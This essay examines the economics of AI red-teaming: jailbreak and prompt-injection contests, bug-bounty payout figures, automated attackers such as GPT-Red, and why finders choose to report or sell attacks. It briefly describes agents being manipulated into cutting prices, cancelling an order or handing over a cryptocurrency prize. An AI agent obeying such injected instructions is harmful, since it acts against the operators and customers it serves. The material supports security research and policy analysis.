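In the indirect injection contest, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with between two and three for the others.

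Much of this difference is in effort rather than skill. The top 50 made about 4,800 attempts each, while the others averaged about 80. The top group's share of attempts was about the same as its share of successes, so its success rate must have been close to everyone else's, at around 3%. The calculation is rough, since the 50 people with the most attempts may not be exactly the 50 with the most successes. Skilled players may also have chosen harder targets, which would lower their success rate.

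The quality of the attacks is better evidence of concentrated skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Three other people each wrote an entire group, and nine people contributed to the fifth.

Attacks that beat the most resistant models also transferred better to other models. Of 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks the researchers took from Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus. A developer could therefore learn more from one person who can beat the most resistant model than from many who can beat only weak ones. A prize for the total number of successes doesn't reflect this, because it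 rewards someone who repeats an easy attack hundreds of times.

Organisers often concentrate the earnings further. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, included a contest for human attackers with $14,600 in prizes for the seven highest scorers. The winner received $8,000, or 55% of this money, and the top three together received 89%, while seventh place received $250. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned a further $200.

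Even successful players may earn little for their time. If Gray Swan had divided the $40,000 from its late 2025 contest by number of successes, each of the top 50 would have received about $700, or 15 cents per attempt, and each of the others about $12. According to Forbes, Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer at the games company Blizzard, earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Arena challenges in nearly a year, or less than $10 per challenge. He started because he found it funny to watch models fail, and later came to see the testing as important because people were using AI to do harm.

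Some contests fund their prizes by charging players. In March 2026 the company Stormrae (2026) announced that 14,959 people had tried to talk an AI agent into giving up a prize in cryptocurrency. Five succeeded and shared more than $28,000. Players bought credits, and 70% of that money went into the prize pool. The event was financially closer to a lottery, with about one winner for every 3,000 players, although Stormrae describes it as AI testing.

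### From contests to paid work

A contest can lead to better-paid work because it gives an employer or client a record of what someone can do. The relaunched Arena offers beginner challenges, shareable certificates, and a way for the best players to get invited to paid tests of real systems. A player who expects to win $700 for three weeks of work may still find it worthwhile if it also brings a 5% chance of a $40,000 contract, which adds $2,000 on average.

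OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their private jailbreak programmes to people with a track record or an earlier invitation. This saves the developers from vetting every applicant from scratch, but it gives an advantage to people who could afford to do the early work for little or no pay.

Google recruits researchers through bugSWAT, a series of invite-only events, some of them focused on AI. It brings them together to attack products it has chosen, lets them talk to its staff, and pays them for the flaws they find. A researcher who normally looks for bugs in websites may spend several days on an AI product because Google invited them, and may keep working on it afterwards. Google can also direct experienced people to a new product before criminals have had much time to study it.

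Invitations work best for finding more people like those a company already knows. A company would readily invite someone with a record of finding web bugs, but nobody would have thought to invite a Melbourne lawyer with no security record. An open contest can find such a person, but the organiser also has to deal with thousands of other entries. A company that wants both kinds of researcher could use open contests to discover people and private events to give them longer, harder tasks.

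### Researchers who use AI, and AI that submits reports

HackerOne calls researchers who use AI tools "bionic hackers" and gives their share as 67% in one place and nearly 70% in another. They use the tools to write reports, develop proofs of concept, refine code and think of ideas. The survey behind the figure covered researchers in general, so it doesn't show how many look for flaws in AI systems. It also gives little indication of how much the tools contribute, because someone who asks a chatbot to correct a report's grammar and someone who lets an agent search a website overnight could both count as users.

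HackerOne's 2025 report also counted over 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, which search for flaws with little or no human help. These agents can find real flaws, but the count excludes reports that HackerOne's clients rejected, so it doesn't give a success rate. It also doesn't show how many independent researchers are involved, because a few companies may be responsible for most of the total. XBOW's tool alone had reported 285 vulnerabilities. Some of the valid reports may concern ordinary websites rather than AI systems.

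Companies that build AI for attacking computer systems may care more about their ranking in bug bounty programmes than about the bounties. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a hacking contest whose organisers invited nine such start-ups, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, though three individuals entered without an invitation. The organisers guessed that the start-ups might already get enough credibility from ranking highly in established bug bounty programmes, or that some might serve particular customers and not need public proof. The first explanation would also explain why a company might pursue many small bounties that barely cover its computing costs.

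AI developers also use automated attackers to find flaws outside bounty programs. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red by rewarding it when it made other models fail, while those models learned to resist. OpenAI then tested it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers in 13%. GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut its prices and cancel a customer's order.

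These are OpenAI's own results, and the two sides had unequal resources. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI used as much computing power to train GPT-Red as for some of its largest post-training jobs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. A contest player has a few weeks of spare time. Still, if developers can find most prompt injections with automated attackers, they will have less reason to pay people for ordinary examples and more reason to pay for approaches the automated attackers miss.

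Contest players may be helping to bring this about. Gray Swan trains Shade on the attacks people submit to the Arena, and it can keep reusing an attack for training even though the player receives a prize only once. It also gave each developer in its late 2025 contest the attacks on that developer's models.

### Why the headline counts are too high

The number of people who look for AI flaws depends heavily on what is counted, as Gray Swan's own figures show.

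| Count | Number |
|---|---|
| "Red-teamers" in the Arena, December 2026 | More than 23,000 |
| Members of the Arena's Discord, October 2026 | About 15,000 |
| Participants in the spring 2025 agent contest | Almost 2,000 |
| Participants in the late 2025 indirect injection contest | 464 |
| People who made about 88% of the attempts in that contest | 50 |

Joining a Discord channel takes a minute, and members who never return still count. Forbes describes the Arena's roughly 15,000 users as security experts, though that wouldn't fit the Melbourne lawyer. Six weeks after Kahn reported the Discord figure, Gray Swan (2026) announced a community of more than 23,000. The $300,000 contest may have attracted 8,000 newcomers, or the company may have started counting something else, such as registered accounts.

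Counts of contest entrants are better, but they can also mislead because they don't show how much each person did. Stormrae called its event record-breaking because it had 14,959 participants, but they sent only 64,526 messages, or about four each. At most 645 of them could have sent 100 or more. Gray Swan's contest had 464 participants, who made over four times as many attempts in total as Stormrae's participants sent messages.

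Adding up the figures from different platforms would make the overcounting worse. A researcher with accounts on HackerOne, Bugcrowd and the Arena would count three times, and someone who opens a second account to get around a ban would count again. Teams, such as the pair who won a prize in Anthropic's February 2025 contest, cause a smaller undercount.

Counting only people with at least one valid report in the past year would exclude idle accounts, but also people who spent months on a system and found nothing. The count would also depend on each programme's scope. Because Google's programme doesn't cover jailbreaks, the count would include someone who sent Google one minor data leak but not someone who sent it ten working jailbreaks.

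## What do the 2025 payout totals show?

HackerOne's clients paid over $2.1 million for AI vulnerabilities in the year to June 2025, more than four times as much as the year before. Google paid about $890,000 for them in 2025. These totals measure spending, which can change even when the amount of research does not. If a firm doubles its rewards and a researcher still finds one bug a year, the firm pays her twice as much for the same amount of work.

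| | HackerOne's clients | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| All rewards | $81 million, up 13% | $17.1 million, up 45% |
| Rewards for AI flaws | Over $2.1 million, up 339% | About $890,000 |
| AI share of all rewards | 2.6% | 5.2% |

The $2.1 million total comes from SecurityBrief Asia's *AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (2025). HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gives the same growth rate and uses platform data from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025, so the "2025" AI total almost certainly covers those twelve months, including the second half of 2024.

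The two AI totals add up to about $3 million, but the periods they cover overlap by only six months. The sum also leaves out OpenAI, whose programmes run on Bugcrowd, and Microsoft. Adding a Bugcrowd total could count some money twice, because Google has let researchers collect its rewards through Bugcrowd since 2024, according to Google (2025).

### What Google's $890,000 covers

News reports differ on Google's AI bounty payouts. According to heise, Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in 2025, including $390,000 from the AI programme it opened that October. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts the new programme's share at $350,000, "bringing the total AI-related payouts to $890,000", which could cover 2025 alone or every year since 2023. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the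 AI programme. Google's own short review of the year gives no AI total.

SecurityWeek's version is unlikely to be literally true, since the programme had existed for less than three months. SecurityWeek also lists $482,000 in "non-AI rewards" from Google's abuse programme, which had handled AI reports until October. So Google may have divided the year's rewards into AI and non-AI, and SecurityWeek may have given the AI part the name of the new programme.

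Earlier figures allow a rough test of the other two readings. Google paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws between 2023 and the launch of the new programme, according to VPNHub's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. It paid over $50,000 of this in the first year, which leaves about $380,000 for the next. The table adds the new programme's $350,000 to $390,000 to each amount.

| Meaning of the $890,000 | Sum of the other figures | Shortfall |
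|---|---|---|
| AI rewards in 2025 | $730,000–$770,000 | $120,000–$160,000 |
| AI rewards since 2023 | $780,000–$820,000 | $70,000–$110,000 |

Neither reading fits exactly, probably because of the $430,000 figure. Google paid over $400,000 for reports from one event in Tokyo in April 2025. Adding the first year's rewards brings the total to more than $450,000, before counting any other AI reports. "More than $430,000" could technically cover this, but Google may still have been deciding some of the Tokyo rewards when it gave the figure.

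Rewards from Google's October event in Mexico City grew in this way. Arghire's *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event* put the total at $458,000 for 107 reports. Google (2026) later put it at $566,000 "to date" for the same number of reports, an increase of 24%. Late rewards on a similar scale for Tokyo would close most of the gap for 2025.

The best reading is therefore heise's, that Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws during 2025. Only heise gives a time period, and its account fits SecurityWeek's division into AI and non-AI rewards. The figures of $350,000 and $390,000 for the new programme can't both be right, but they differ by less than 5% of the year's AI total.

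### How live events affect Google's total

Google held four of its invite-only bugSWAT events in 2025.

| Event | Reports | Rewards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, April (AI) | 70+ | $400,000+ | $5,700 |
| Sunnyvale, June (cloud) | 130 | $1,600,000 | $12,300 |
| Las Vegas, August | 77 | $380,000 | $4,900 |
| Mexico City, October (AI, Android, cloud and others) | 107 | $566,000 | $5,300 |

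The events account for about $2.9 million, or 17% of everything Google paid in 2025. The Tokyo event alone accounts for about 45% of the AI total. AI was also one of the targets in Mexico City, so events may have produced more than half of Google's AI rewards that year. These rewards paid for real work, but their total depended on how many events Google decided to hold.

Google paid eight times as much for the Tokyo event as in its first year of AI rewards, for half as many reports. The invited researchers probably found more serious flaws, and Google may have paid more generously for them. The difference in payouts therefore doesn't show that the event involved eight times as much research.

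Google's abuse programme allows a fairer comparison with 2024, when it still covered AI and paid over $290,000 for more than 250 valid bugs. In 2025, AI and non-AI rewards together came to about $1.37 million, nearly five times as much, or more than three times as much without the Tokyo rewards. Moving AI into a separate programme can't explain the increase, because both totals include both kinds of reward. But non-AI rewards alone rose by at least 60%, so part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI.

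It is also unclear which rewards the AI total includes. For example, researchers found a logic error in Gemini that let them bypass the lock screen on Android devices. Google could count that reward under AI or under Android.

Google paid 747 researchers across all its programmes in 2025, up from 660. The average amount per researcher rose 28%, from about $17,900 to $22,900, while the number of researchers rose 13%. Most of the growth in spending therefore came from larger payments per person. The totals don't show whether those people worked longer hours, found more serious flaws or earned more for the same work.

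### Breaking down HackerOne's growth

HackerOne's total AI payouts equal the number of programmes multiplied by the average number of valid reports per programme and the average payout per report. HackerOne's report gives growth rates for payouts, valid AI reports and programmes, which can be used to calculate the growth in reports per programme and in average payout.

| Quantity | Change in a year | Multiplied by |
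|---|---|---|
| Payouts for valid AI reports | +339% | 4.39 |
| Valid AI reports | +210% | 3.10 |
| Programmes with AI | +270% | 3.70 |
| Average payout per valid AI report | +42% | 4.39 ÷ 3.10 = 1.42 |
| Valid AI reports per programme | −16% | 3.10 ÷ 3.70 = 0.84 |

If HackerOne measured all three series over the same period and with the same definition of AI, payouts in the previous year were about $480,000. At the old average payout, the tripling of reports would have raised them to about $1.48 million. The other $620,000, about 38% of the increase, came from the higher average payout per report. The 339% growth in payouts therefore overstates even the growth in reports.

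#### Why the average payout rose

The average may have risen because programmes raised their rates, researchers found more serious flaws, or a few programmes paid unusually large rewards. The average bounty across the whole platform rose by only 4%, to $1,090, so a general rise in bounties explains little of the 42% increase.

Large rewards could easily distort the AI average. HackerOne's 100 largest programmes, about 5% of its programmes, paid $51 million of the $81 million, according to SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase*. If one AI developer had paid 20 rewards of $25,000 for jailbreaks, it would have contributed $500,000, nearly a quarter of the AI total. That could have raised the average even if other researchers earned the same as before.

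#### How many programmes cover AI?

The fall in reports per programme suggests that companies opened their AI systems to testing faster than researchers found flaws in them. But this result depends on the number of programmes, which HackerOne has described inconsistently. HackerOne's (2025) press release said that 1,121 programmes had AI in scope. The full report counts programmes that had AI in scope *or* received a valid AI report. Under the second definition, a researcher who finds an AI flaw can add a programme to the count, so the number of programmes rises with the number of reports. SecurityBrief Asia uses the same figure for new AI assets, which it says rose by 73%.

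In November 2026, HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, gave a much lower growth rate, saying that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years (Help Net Security, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, 2026). This can't be the count that rose 3.7-fold in a single year, unless nearly half the programmes later dropped AI. Even if all the doubling happened in the first year, valid reports per programme would have risen by 55% instead of falling by 16%. The available figures therefore don't show whether each programme received more AI reports or fewer. The 42% rise in the average payout is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the number of programmes.

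#### Did research activity surge?

Valid AI reports tripled, which is better evidence of a surge than the payouts, but the increase also has causes other than extra work. Suppose a researcher reported a prompt injection in a shop's chatbot every month for two years, and the shop added the chatbot to its scope after the first year. The number of valid reports would rise from zero in the first year to 12 in the second, even though the researcher's habits hadn't changed. Wider scope can also attract new work. HackerOne found that programmes that had updated their scope in the past six months received over four times as many submissions as those that had last updated it more than 18 months ago, though this may be because popular programmes update their rules more often.

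Some of the growth may come from new labels. If a shop's AI assistant reveals another customer's order, staff could classify the flaw as broken access control or as an AI system disclosing sensitive information. Among ordinary bugs, rewards for "improper authorization" fell by 43% in a year while those for two closely related categories rose, a similar change that HackerOne attributes to more precise classification. Valid reports of all kinds rose by only 7%, so AI reports could have grown partly because reports moved from other categories.

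HackerOne's survey of researchers doesn't depend on rewards or labels. The share who said they focused on AI rose from 9% to 19% in a year. If the total number of researchers stayed about the same, the number focused on AI roughly doubled, which is much less than payouts grew. The survey is imprecise because its 1,825 respondents chose to take part, and 41% of those who answered another question said they were already testing AI systems.

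Higher rewards may also have caused some of the extra reports, so the two parts of the growth may not be independent. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a programme cut its bounties by at least 20%. In the following 12 weeks, valid reports fell by an average of 22%, and critical ones by half. But HackerOne compared each programme only with its own past. Some may have cut their bounties just as researchers were running out of bugs to find, in which case reports would have fallen anyway.

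### What the totals leave out

Bounty totals include only work that led to a payment. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that the security company has received 7,091 submissions to its public programme since December 2017 and paid for 1,343, or 19%. The unpaid submissions may include duplicates and mistakes, but researchers still spent time on them. A researcher could also spend a month on Gemini jailbreaks, which Google's programme excludes, or on testing an agent and finding it secure, and add nothing to Google's total.

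Companies also pay for testing under private contracts. Synack (2026), which sells security testing, reported that AI assignments on its platform rose by 120% in 2025. It didn't say how many there were, and it has an interest in showing that demand is growing. AI developers' own red teams do similar work for a salary.

Contest prizes are often separate from HackerOne's $2.1 million AI total too. Gray Swan's two large agent contests of 2025 offered $211,800, about a tenth of that total, and players made about two million attempts. However, the total may already include the $55,000 from Anthropic's February 2025 jailbreak contest, because the contest fell within HackerOne's reporting year and HackerOne publicised the results.

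Finally, the totals omit flaws that researchers keep to themselves. In a survey by Bugcrowd (2026), 65% of hackers said they had chosen not to disclose vulnerabilities because there was no clear way to report them. The survey covered flaws of every kind, and the 65% would include anyone who had done this even once.

These omissions mean the totals understate activity, but the growth rates aren't necessarily wrong. If paid and unpaid work both tripled and rewards per finding stayed the same, payouts would triple too. The growth rate is misleading when people move between unpaid and paid work. For example, a hobbyist who used to post attacks on social media might start reporting them for money. HackerOne's total would rise, although the hobbyist was doing the same research as before.

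### What the money would buy in full-time work

The table divides the payout totals by three yearly incomes to give an idea of how large the totals are. The lowest income is HackerOne's figure for researchers' average yearly earnings on its platform. The other two are round figures for the cost of employing a security specialist.

| Yearly income or cost | Full-time researchers for HackerOne's $2.1 million | For Google's $890,000 |
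|---|---|---|
| $39,500 | 53 | 23 |
| $100,000 | 21 | 9 |
| $200,000 | 11 | 4 |

HackerOne's AI payouts rose 339% from the previous year, from enough to pay about five full-time salaries of $100,000 to enough to pay 21. That money was spread over a platform with more than 1,950 programmes. A large percentage increase is easier to reach from such a low starting point. One company could have doubled the previous year's total by paying for ten exceptional flaws at $48,000 each.

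The number of people who did the work is certainly higher. In HackerOne's survey, 31% of researchers spent one to nine hours a week hacking, and only 29% spent 30 or more. If 19% of the 1,825 respondents focused on AI, that is about 350 people, and an equal split of $2.1 million would have given them $6,000 each.

The number of hours researchers worked is much less certain. Anthropic's February contest paid about $15 per hour of participants' effort. At that rate, $2.1 million would pay for 140,000 hours, or 70 people working full time for a year. At $200,000 per person per year, it would pay for about 11 people. So the same payout total could represent very different amounts of research, depending on how much unpaid time researchers put in.

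### Totals for 2026

Bounty payments continued to grow after the 2025 reports. HackerOne (2026) reports $89.1 million in payouts and 92,194 valid reports for July 2025 to June 2026, up about 10% and 9%. Valid reports about AI grew by 222% in two years, but HackerOne gives no payout total for them.

That AI growth rate is surprisingly low, because valid AI reports had already grown by 210% in the first of the two years. That would leave growth of only about 4% in the second (3.22 divided by 3.10). If both figures count the same kinds of reports, AI reports had nearly stopped growing by the time HackerOne announced the surge. But HackerOne may have changed what it counts. Its 2025 report used categories such as "overreliance" and "model theft", while the 2026 edition lists "misinformation" and "system prompt leakage". A new classification could have removed some reports from the AI total or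 changed the starting figure.

Sprague said payouts to researchers in the first half of 2026 were 26% higher than a year earlier, and growth accelerated in the third quarter. If HackerOne's payouts were evenly spread over the year to June 2025, the 26% rise and the 10% increase in the following year's total imply that payouts fell by about 6% in the second half of 2025 and then rose sharply. This estimate is rough because Sprague may have counted payments that the annual bounty total leaves out.

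The recent growth is also harder to interpret as a rise in human effort, because AI-written reports surged over the same period. Sprague said submissions had grown 2.8-fold since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9-fold, so the valid share had fallen by about a third. She couldn't say how much of either increase came from AI, because many good reports now combine a person's work with a model's. If a tool lets someone find three flaws in the time one used to take, valid reports can triple without extra hours of work.

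According to Sprague, programmes now pay more for critical and novel flaws, and little or nothing for minor ones that a tool can find. This could raise payouts while reducing the number of people who earn anything.

ThaiCERT reported in May that Google expected its payouts to keep rising in 2026. OpenAI's will probably rise too, because in November it raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for most security flaws to more than four times their previous level, on average. If OpenAI received the same reports in 2027 as in 2026, its payouts could quadruple. That would nearly match the growth in HackerOne's AI payouts, without any additional research.

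### What would measure activity better?

A platform could reduce the effects of price and scope by tracking only the programmes that had the same AI products in scope, at the same rewards, in both years. For these, it would publish how many researchers submitted anything and the numbers of submissions, valid reports and payments. If 40 people sent 200 reports in the first year and 80 people sent 400 in the second, activity had clearly grown. If the same 40 people sent 400 in the second year, they might have worked harder or used better tools.

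HackerOne has the records to make such a comparison. Google could also separate event rewards from the rest and count each reward by the date of the report instead of the date of payment. Rewards for the Mexico City reports would then count towards October 2025, regardless of when Google decided the amounts.

These figures would still leave out people who look for flaws and don't find any. The estimates of hours spent on Anthropic's contests avoid this problem because they include unsuccessful participants. HackerOne already asks researchers how many hours a week they spend hacking and which kinds of system they test. It could also ask how many of those hours they spend on AI.

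## Do bounties draw effort away from hidden attack methods?

Bounties bring in reports, but the evidence doesn't show how many describe attacks the finder would otherwise have sold or kept secret. Studies of ordinary software suggest that a large increase in rewards mainly changes which flaws researchers look for. A bounty also does little to protect people if an attacker who loses one method can easily find another.

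### A finder's choices

Someone who finds a working jailbreak can report it, publish it, sell it privately, use it or keep it for later. Reporting it is worth

*aR* + *F* − *L*

Here *a* is the chance that the programme pays, *R* is the reward, *F* is the value of a better reputation, and *L* is the expected cost of any legal trouble from reporting. Selling it is worth

*sP* − *K* − *M*

where *s* is the chance that the buyer pays the agreed price *P*, and *K* is the expected cost of legal trouble from the sale. *M* is the moral cost, meaning the smallest sum that would persuade the finder to do something they think is wrong.

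Suppose a private buyer offers $20,000 and has an 80% chance of paying, and the finder values the legal risk at $3,000. A sale is then worth $13,000, before counting any moral objection to selling. A bounty programme offers $10,000, pays for half of these reports, promises not to sue and gives the finder a boost in reputation worth $1,000, so reporting is worth $6,000. If the programme doubles its reward, reporting is worth $11,000. The table shows what four imaginary finders would do.

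| Finder | Moral cost of selling | Value of selling | Value of publishing | Choice at $10,000 | Choice at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | $0 | $13,000 | $2,000 | Sells | Sells |
| Carla | $4,000 | $9,000 | $2,000 | Sells | Reports |
| Dev | $30,000 | −$17,000 | $2,000 | Reports | Reports |
| Ella | $30,000 | −$17,000 | $8,000 | Publishes | Reports |

The higher bounty stops a sale only if the finder's moral cost is between $2,000 and $7,000, as Carla's is. Ben still earns more by selling, and Dev would never have sold. Ella also changes her mind, but her method would otherwise have been public, so the bounty doesn't reveal a hidden method.

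If 100 finders include five like Ben, five like Carla, 80 like Dev and ten like Ella, the number of reports rises from 80 to 95. Only five of the 15 extra reports describe methods that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The programme's spending rises by $550,000, from $400,000 to $950,000, or $110,000 for each of those five methods. These results depend on the mix of finders, and nobody knows the real mix.

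The programme could have won Ella over without raising its reward by letting her publish after a fix, which would have given her both the bounty and the audience. The confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic require in their private jailbreak programmes rule this out, so those programmes have to pay more to attract people like her.

If the programme rejects Carla's jailbreak as out of scope and leaves it working, she can still go back to the buyer and sell it. When a contest pays only the first winner, whoever comes second may also be tempted to sell. Some finders want to keep using what they found. A novelist who has worked out how to make a chatbot write gory battle scenes loses that ability when the developer fixes the flaw, so a bounty has to compensate for that loss too.

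### What a rise in reports can mean

When a developer raises its rewards and receives more reports, there are at least three possible explanations. Finders may be reporting methods they would otherwise have hidden, as Carla does (*diversion*). People may be looking for flaws they would not otherwise have looked for (*new research*). The developer may also be paying for flaws that people would have reported anyway, for example when someone who used to email reports to the security team without payment starts using the bounty form.

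| Effect | Reports to the bounty | Methods found by anyone | Methods kept hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Rise | No change | Fall |
| New research | Rise | Rise | No immediate change |
| Payment for what people would have reported anyway | May rise | No change | No change |

All three can raise the number of bounty reports, but only diversion directly takes a method away from someone who would have used or sold it. New research can still help when researchers find a flaw before an attacker does.

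### How reports respond to price

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, made what they describe as the first academic estimate of how strongly bounty hunters respond to money. They used internal records from HackerOne, where Ng worked, covering more than 50,000 valid reports from August 2014 to January 2020. They estimated that a 1% increase in reward brings a typical programme 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports, an *elasticity* of 0.1 to 0.2. Doubling the reward would therefore bring in 10% to 20% more, or in their model about half an extra report a month for a programme that normally receives four.

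Most of the extra money from such an increase in rewards goes to people who would have reported anyway. Suppose a programme pays $1,000 each for 100 reports, then doubles the reward and receives 120. Its spending rises from $100,000 to $240,000. The programme has paid an extra $140,000 for 20 more reports, or $7,000 each, and $100,000 of that extra money went to the original 100 reports.

Researchers may respond to higher rewards more strongly than Sridhar and Ng estimated. The pair used statistical techniques to deal with two-way causation in some of their variables, such as how fast a firm fixes flaws, but not in the bounty. A firm might raise its rewards because reports have dried up, which would make higher rewards look less effective than they are. They also couldn't measure severity. A programme that doubled its rewards might receive fewer trivial reports and more critical ones, and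 their model would show no change. Managers at HackerOne told them that newcomers care least about price and the best hackers care most.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for its least important ones unchanged. The researchers, all affiliated with Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months starting that July. They excluded flaws found through grants and live events and counted each flaw once, even if several people reported it.

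| Type of flaw | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About 37 | About 50 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| In the most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| In exceptionally good reports | 1.50 | 5.66 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

The overall elasticity is close to what Sridhar and Ng found on HackerOne, but reports of the most valuable flaws increased much more. The intervals are wide because the numbers are small. Google received reports of six flaws in its most sensitive products in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months.

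Wang and colleagues also report that researchers who had taken part before July 2024 found fewer flaws in total after that date, but more of the most valuable kinds. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a small group of them was unusually productive. The higher rewards seem to have shifted experienced researchers toward the most valuable flaws and attracted a few skilled newcomers.

Other changes may explain part of the increase. Google opened a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and when the researchers removed cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, though valuable flaws still became more common. Google also changed the product categories in its reward table in July, which may have affected the count for the most sensitive products. The elasticities also depend on average payouts, which can change even when posted rewards don't. In two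 Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed about the same, the average payout per flaw rose by 76%.

A firm's records can't show whether bounties draw effort away from hidden attack methods, because they contain only reported flaws. If a researcher reported a flaw in August 2024, Google's data don't show whether the same person would have sold it in June, before Google raised its rewards. The experienced researchers in the study had already been reporting to Google at the old rewards, which suggests that many of them were not choosing between Google and a criminal buyer. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy working attacks and may resell them to people who want to use them, tend to offer prices orders of magnitude higher than bounties, but for a much narrower range of flaws. Google's increase left most of that price gap.

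### When researchers move between programmes

A new bounty can also draw effort from other bounties. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Reports typically peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined. On the paper's fitted curve, a programme receives about a fifth as many reports per week after a year as in its first week. A researcher who has found several flaws in one programme can usually expect to earn more by switching to another than by continuing to search the first.

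They found that existing programmes received about 1.2 fewer reports on average for each new programme that opened in a given month. Young programmes lost the most. In the version of their model that allows for lasting differences between programmes, the effect shrinks to zero once a programme is about 16 months old.

Sridhar and Ng found no statistically significant effect of this kind and criticised the earlier result because firms may open programmes when existing ones are receiving many reports. That is a real problem, but it would make new programmes coincide with more reports elsewhere, so it can't easily explain why Maillart and colleagues found fewer. Sridhar and Ng's own estimates are also negative, and too imprecise to rule out a loss. Their sample consisted of programmes that had started as private, which may keep a steadier group of researchers.

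An AI bounty may get many of its reports from people who would otherwise have been testing the systems of shops and banks. This would shift attention from other products to AI products, while attackers would keep the methods they already had.

### Private buyers and other reasons to withhold

Sridhar and Ng found that financial firms received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than firms in other industries, and retailers 1.4 fewer. These are large differences, since the median programme receives four, and they might reflect finders selling flaws privately. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, has suggested that hackers consider what else they could do with a flaw. A criminal can make money more easily from a flaw in a bank than from one in a social network. But banks may also receive fewer reports because they spend more on security and have fewer flaws.

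Fear of a lawsuit can stop a researcher from reporting a flaw even when nobody wants to buy it. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly 25% said they had withheld a vulnerability because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal liability. Such fear means a high *L* in the finder's choice. If a researcher thinks reporting carries a 5% risk of a $100,000 lawsuit, a safe harbour is worth as much to them as $5,000 in extra reward, and it costs the company almost nothing. More than a third of the AI companies in Piao and colleagues' sample had no public channel for reports, so clear rules might lead researchers to report more hidden methods than higher rewards would.

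Maillart and colleagues make a similar case for convenience. They compare bounties to Apple's music store, which they say captured most of the black market in music by making downloads cheap and easy. A programme that pays quickly and explains its decisions leaves researchers with less reason to deal with a buyer they can't trust.

#### What an AI attack is worth to a private buyer

No economic studies of AI bounties closely match those of ordinary bounties, and reliable prices for private sales of AI attacks are hard to find. We can still reason about what a buyer would pay.

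A jailbreak for ChatGPT or Claude should usually be worth less than an exploit for a phone. The model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer may notice the attack in its records and block it, while a phone's maker normally can't see what happens on someone's phone. A buyer also has no reason to pay much for a jailbreak if a freely available model gives the same answer without one. The price should be high only when the jailbreak unlocks an ability unique to the strongest models, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software.

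A buyer of an indirect prompt injection wants the victim's data and can't get it from another model. The price should be closer to that of an ordinary software flaw that exposes the same data, so developers that want to compete with private buyers have more reason to pay well for indirect prompt injections than for most jailbreaks.

0DIN's purchases show that people will sell jailbreaks to someone other than the developer, but they aren't evidence of criminal demand, because 0DIN is a bounty programme with published terms. For many jailbreakers, the realistic alternative to reporting a method is posting it on social media, as it was for the hobbyists Inie and colleagues interviewed. Bounties that attract these people mostly lead them to report methods they would otherwise have published.

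There is also little evidence that the attacks people report are the ones criminals use. Parameter Labs found no sign that anyone had exploited the ChatGPT flaw it found, and Google described the calendar attacks on Gemini as theoretical. Both cases look more like new research than effort diverted from hidden attacks. But these are only two cases, and an outside researcher would struggle to detect a method that someone else was using in secret. Anthropic could measure the overlap better because it accepts reports of universal jailbreaks seen on forums and could check whether any had already appeared in its own records.

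### Does removing a flaw help anyone?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether finding and disclosing flaws does any good even when researchers have no wish to misuse them. When a vendor announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers learn about the flaw too, and they can exploit everyone who is slow to install the fix. Call the cost of those attacks *C*pub. If the researcher had kept quiet, there might have been no attacks at all. But there is a probability *p* that an attacker would have found the flaw independently. The attacker would then have exploited it in secret, at a cost of *C*priv, until someone noticed and the public attacks followed. Disclosure therefore lowers the expected cost of attacks only if

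*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If secret and public attacks would each cost $1 million, *p* must be more than 50%.

Rescorla argued that *p* may be far lower. If a program contains a limited number of flaws, researchers should find fewer as they use up the supply. He looked for such a decline among 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a database of known vulnerabilities, grouping them by the year they entered the software. Of the four years he tested, only flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline. If researchers aren't reducing the supply, the number of remaining flaws is effectively infinite, and an attacker is very unlikely to find the same one a researcher has just found.

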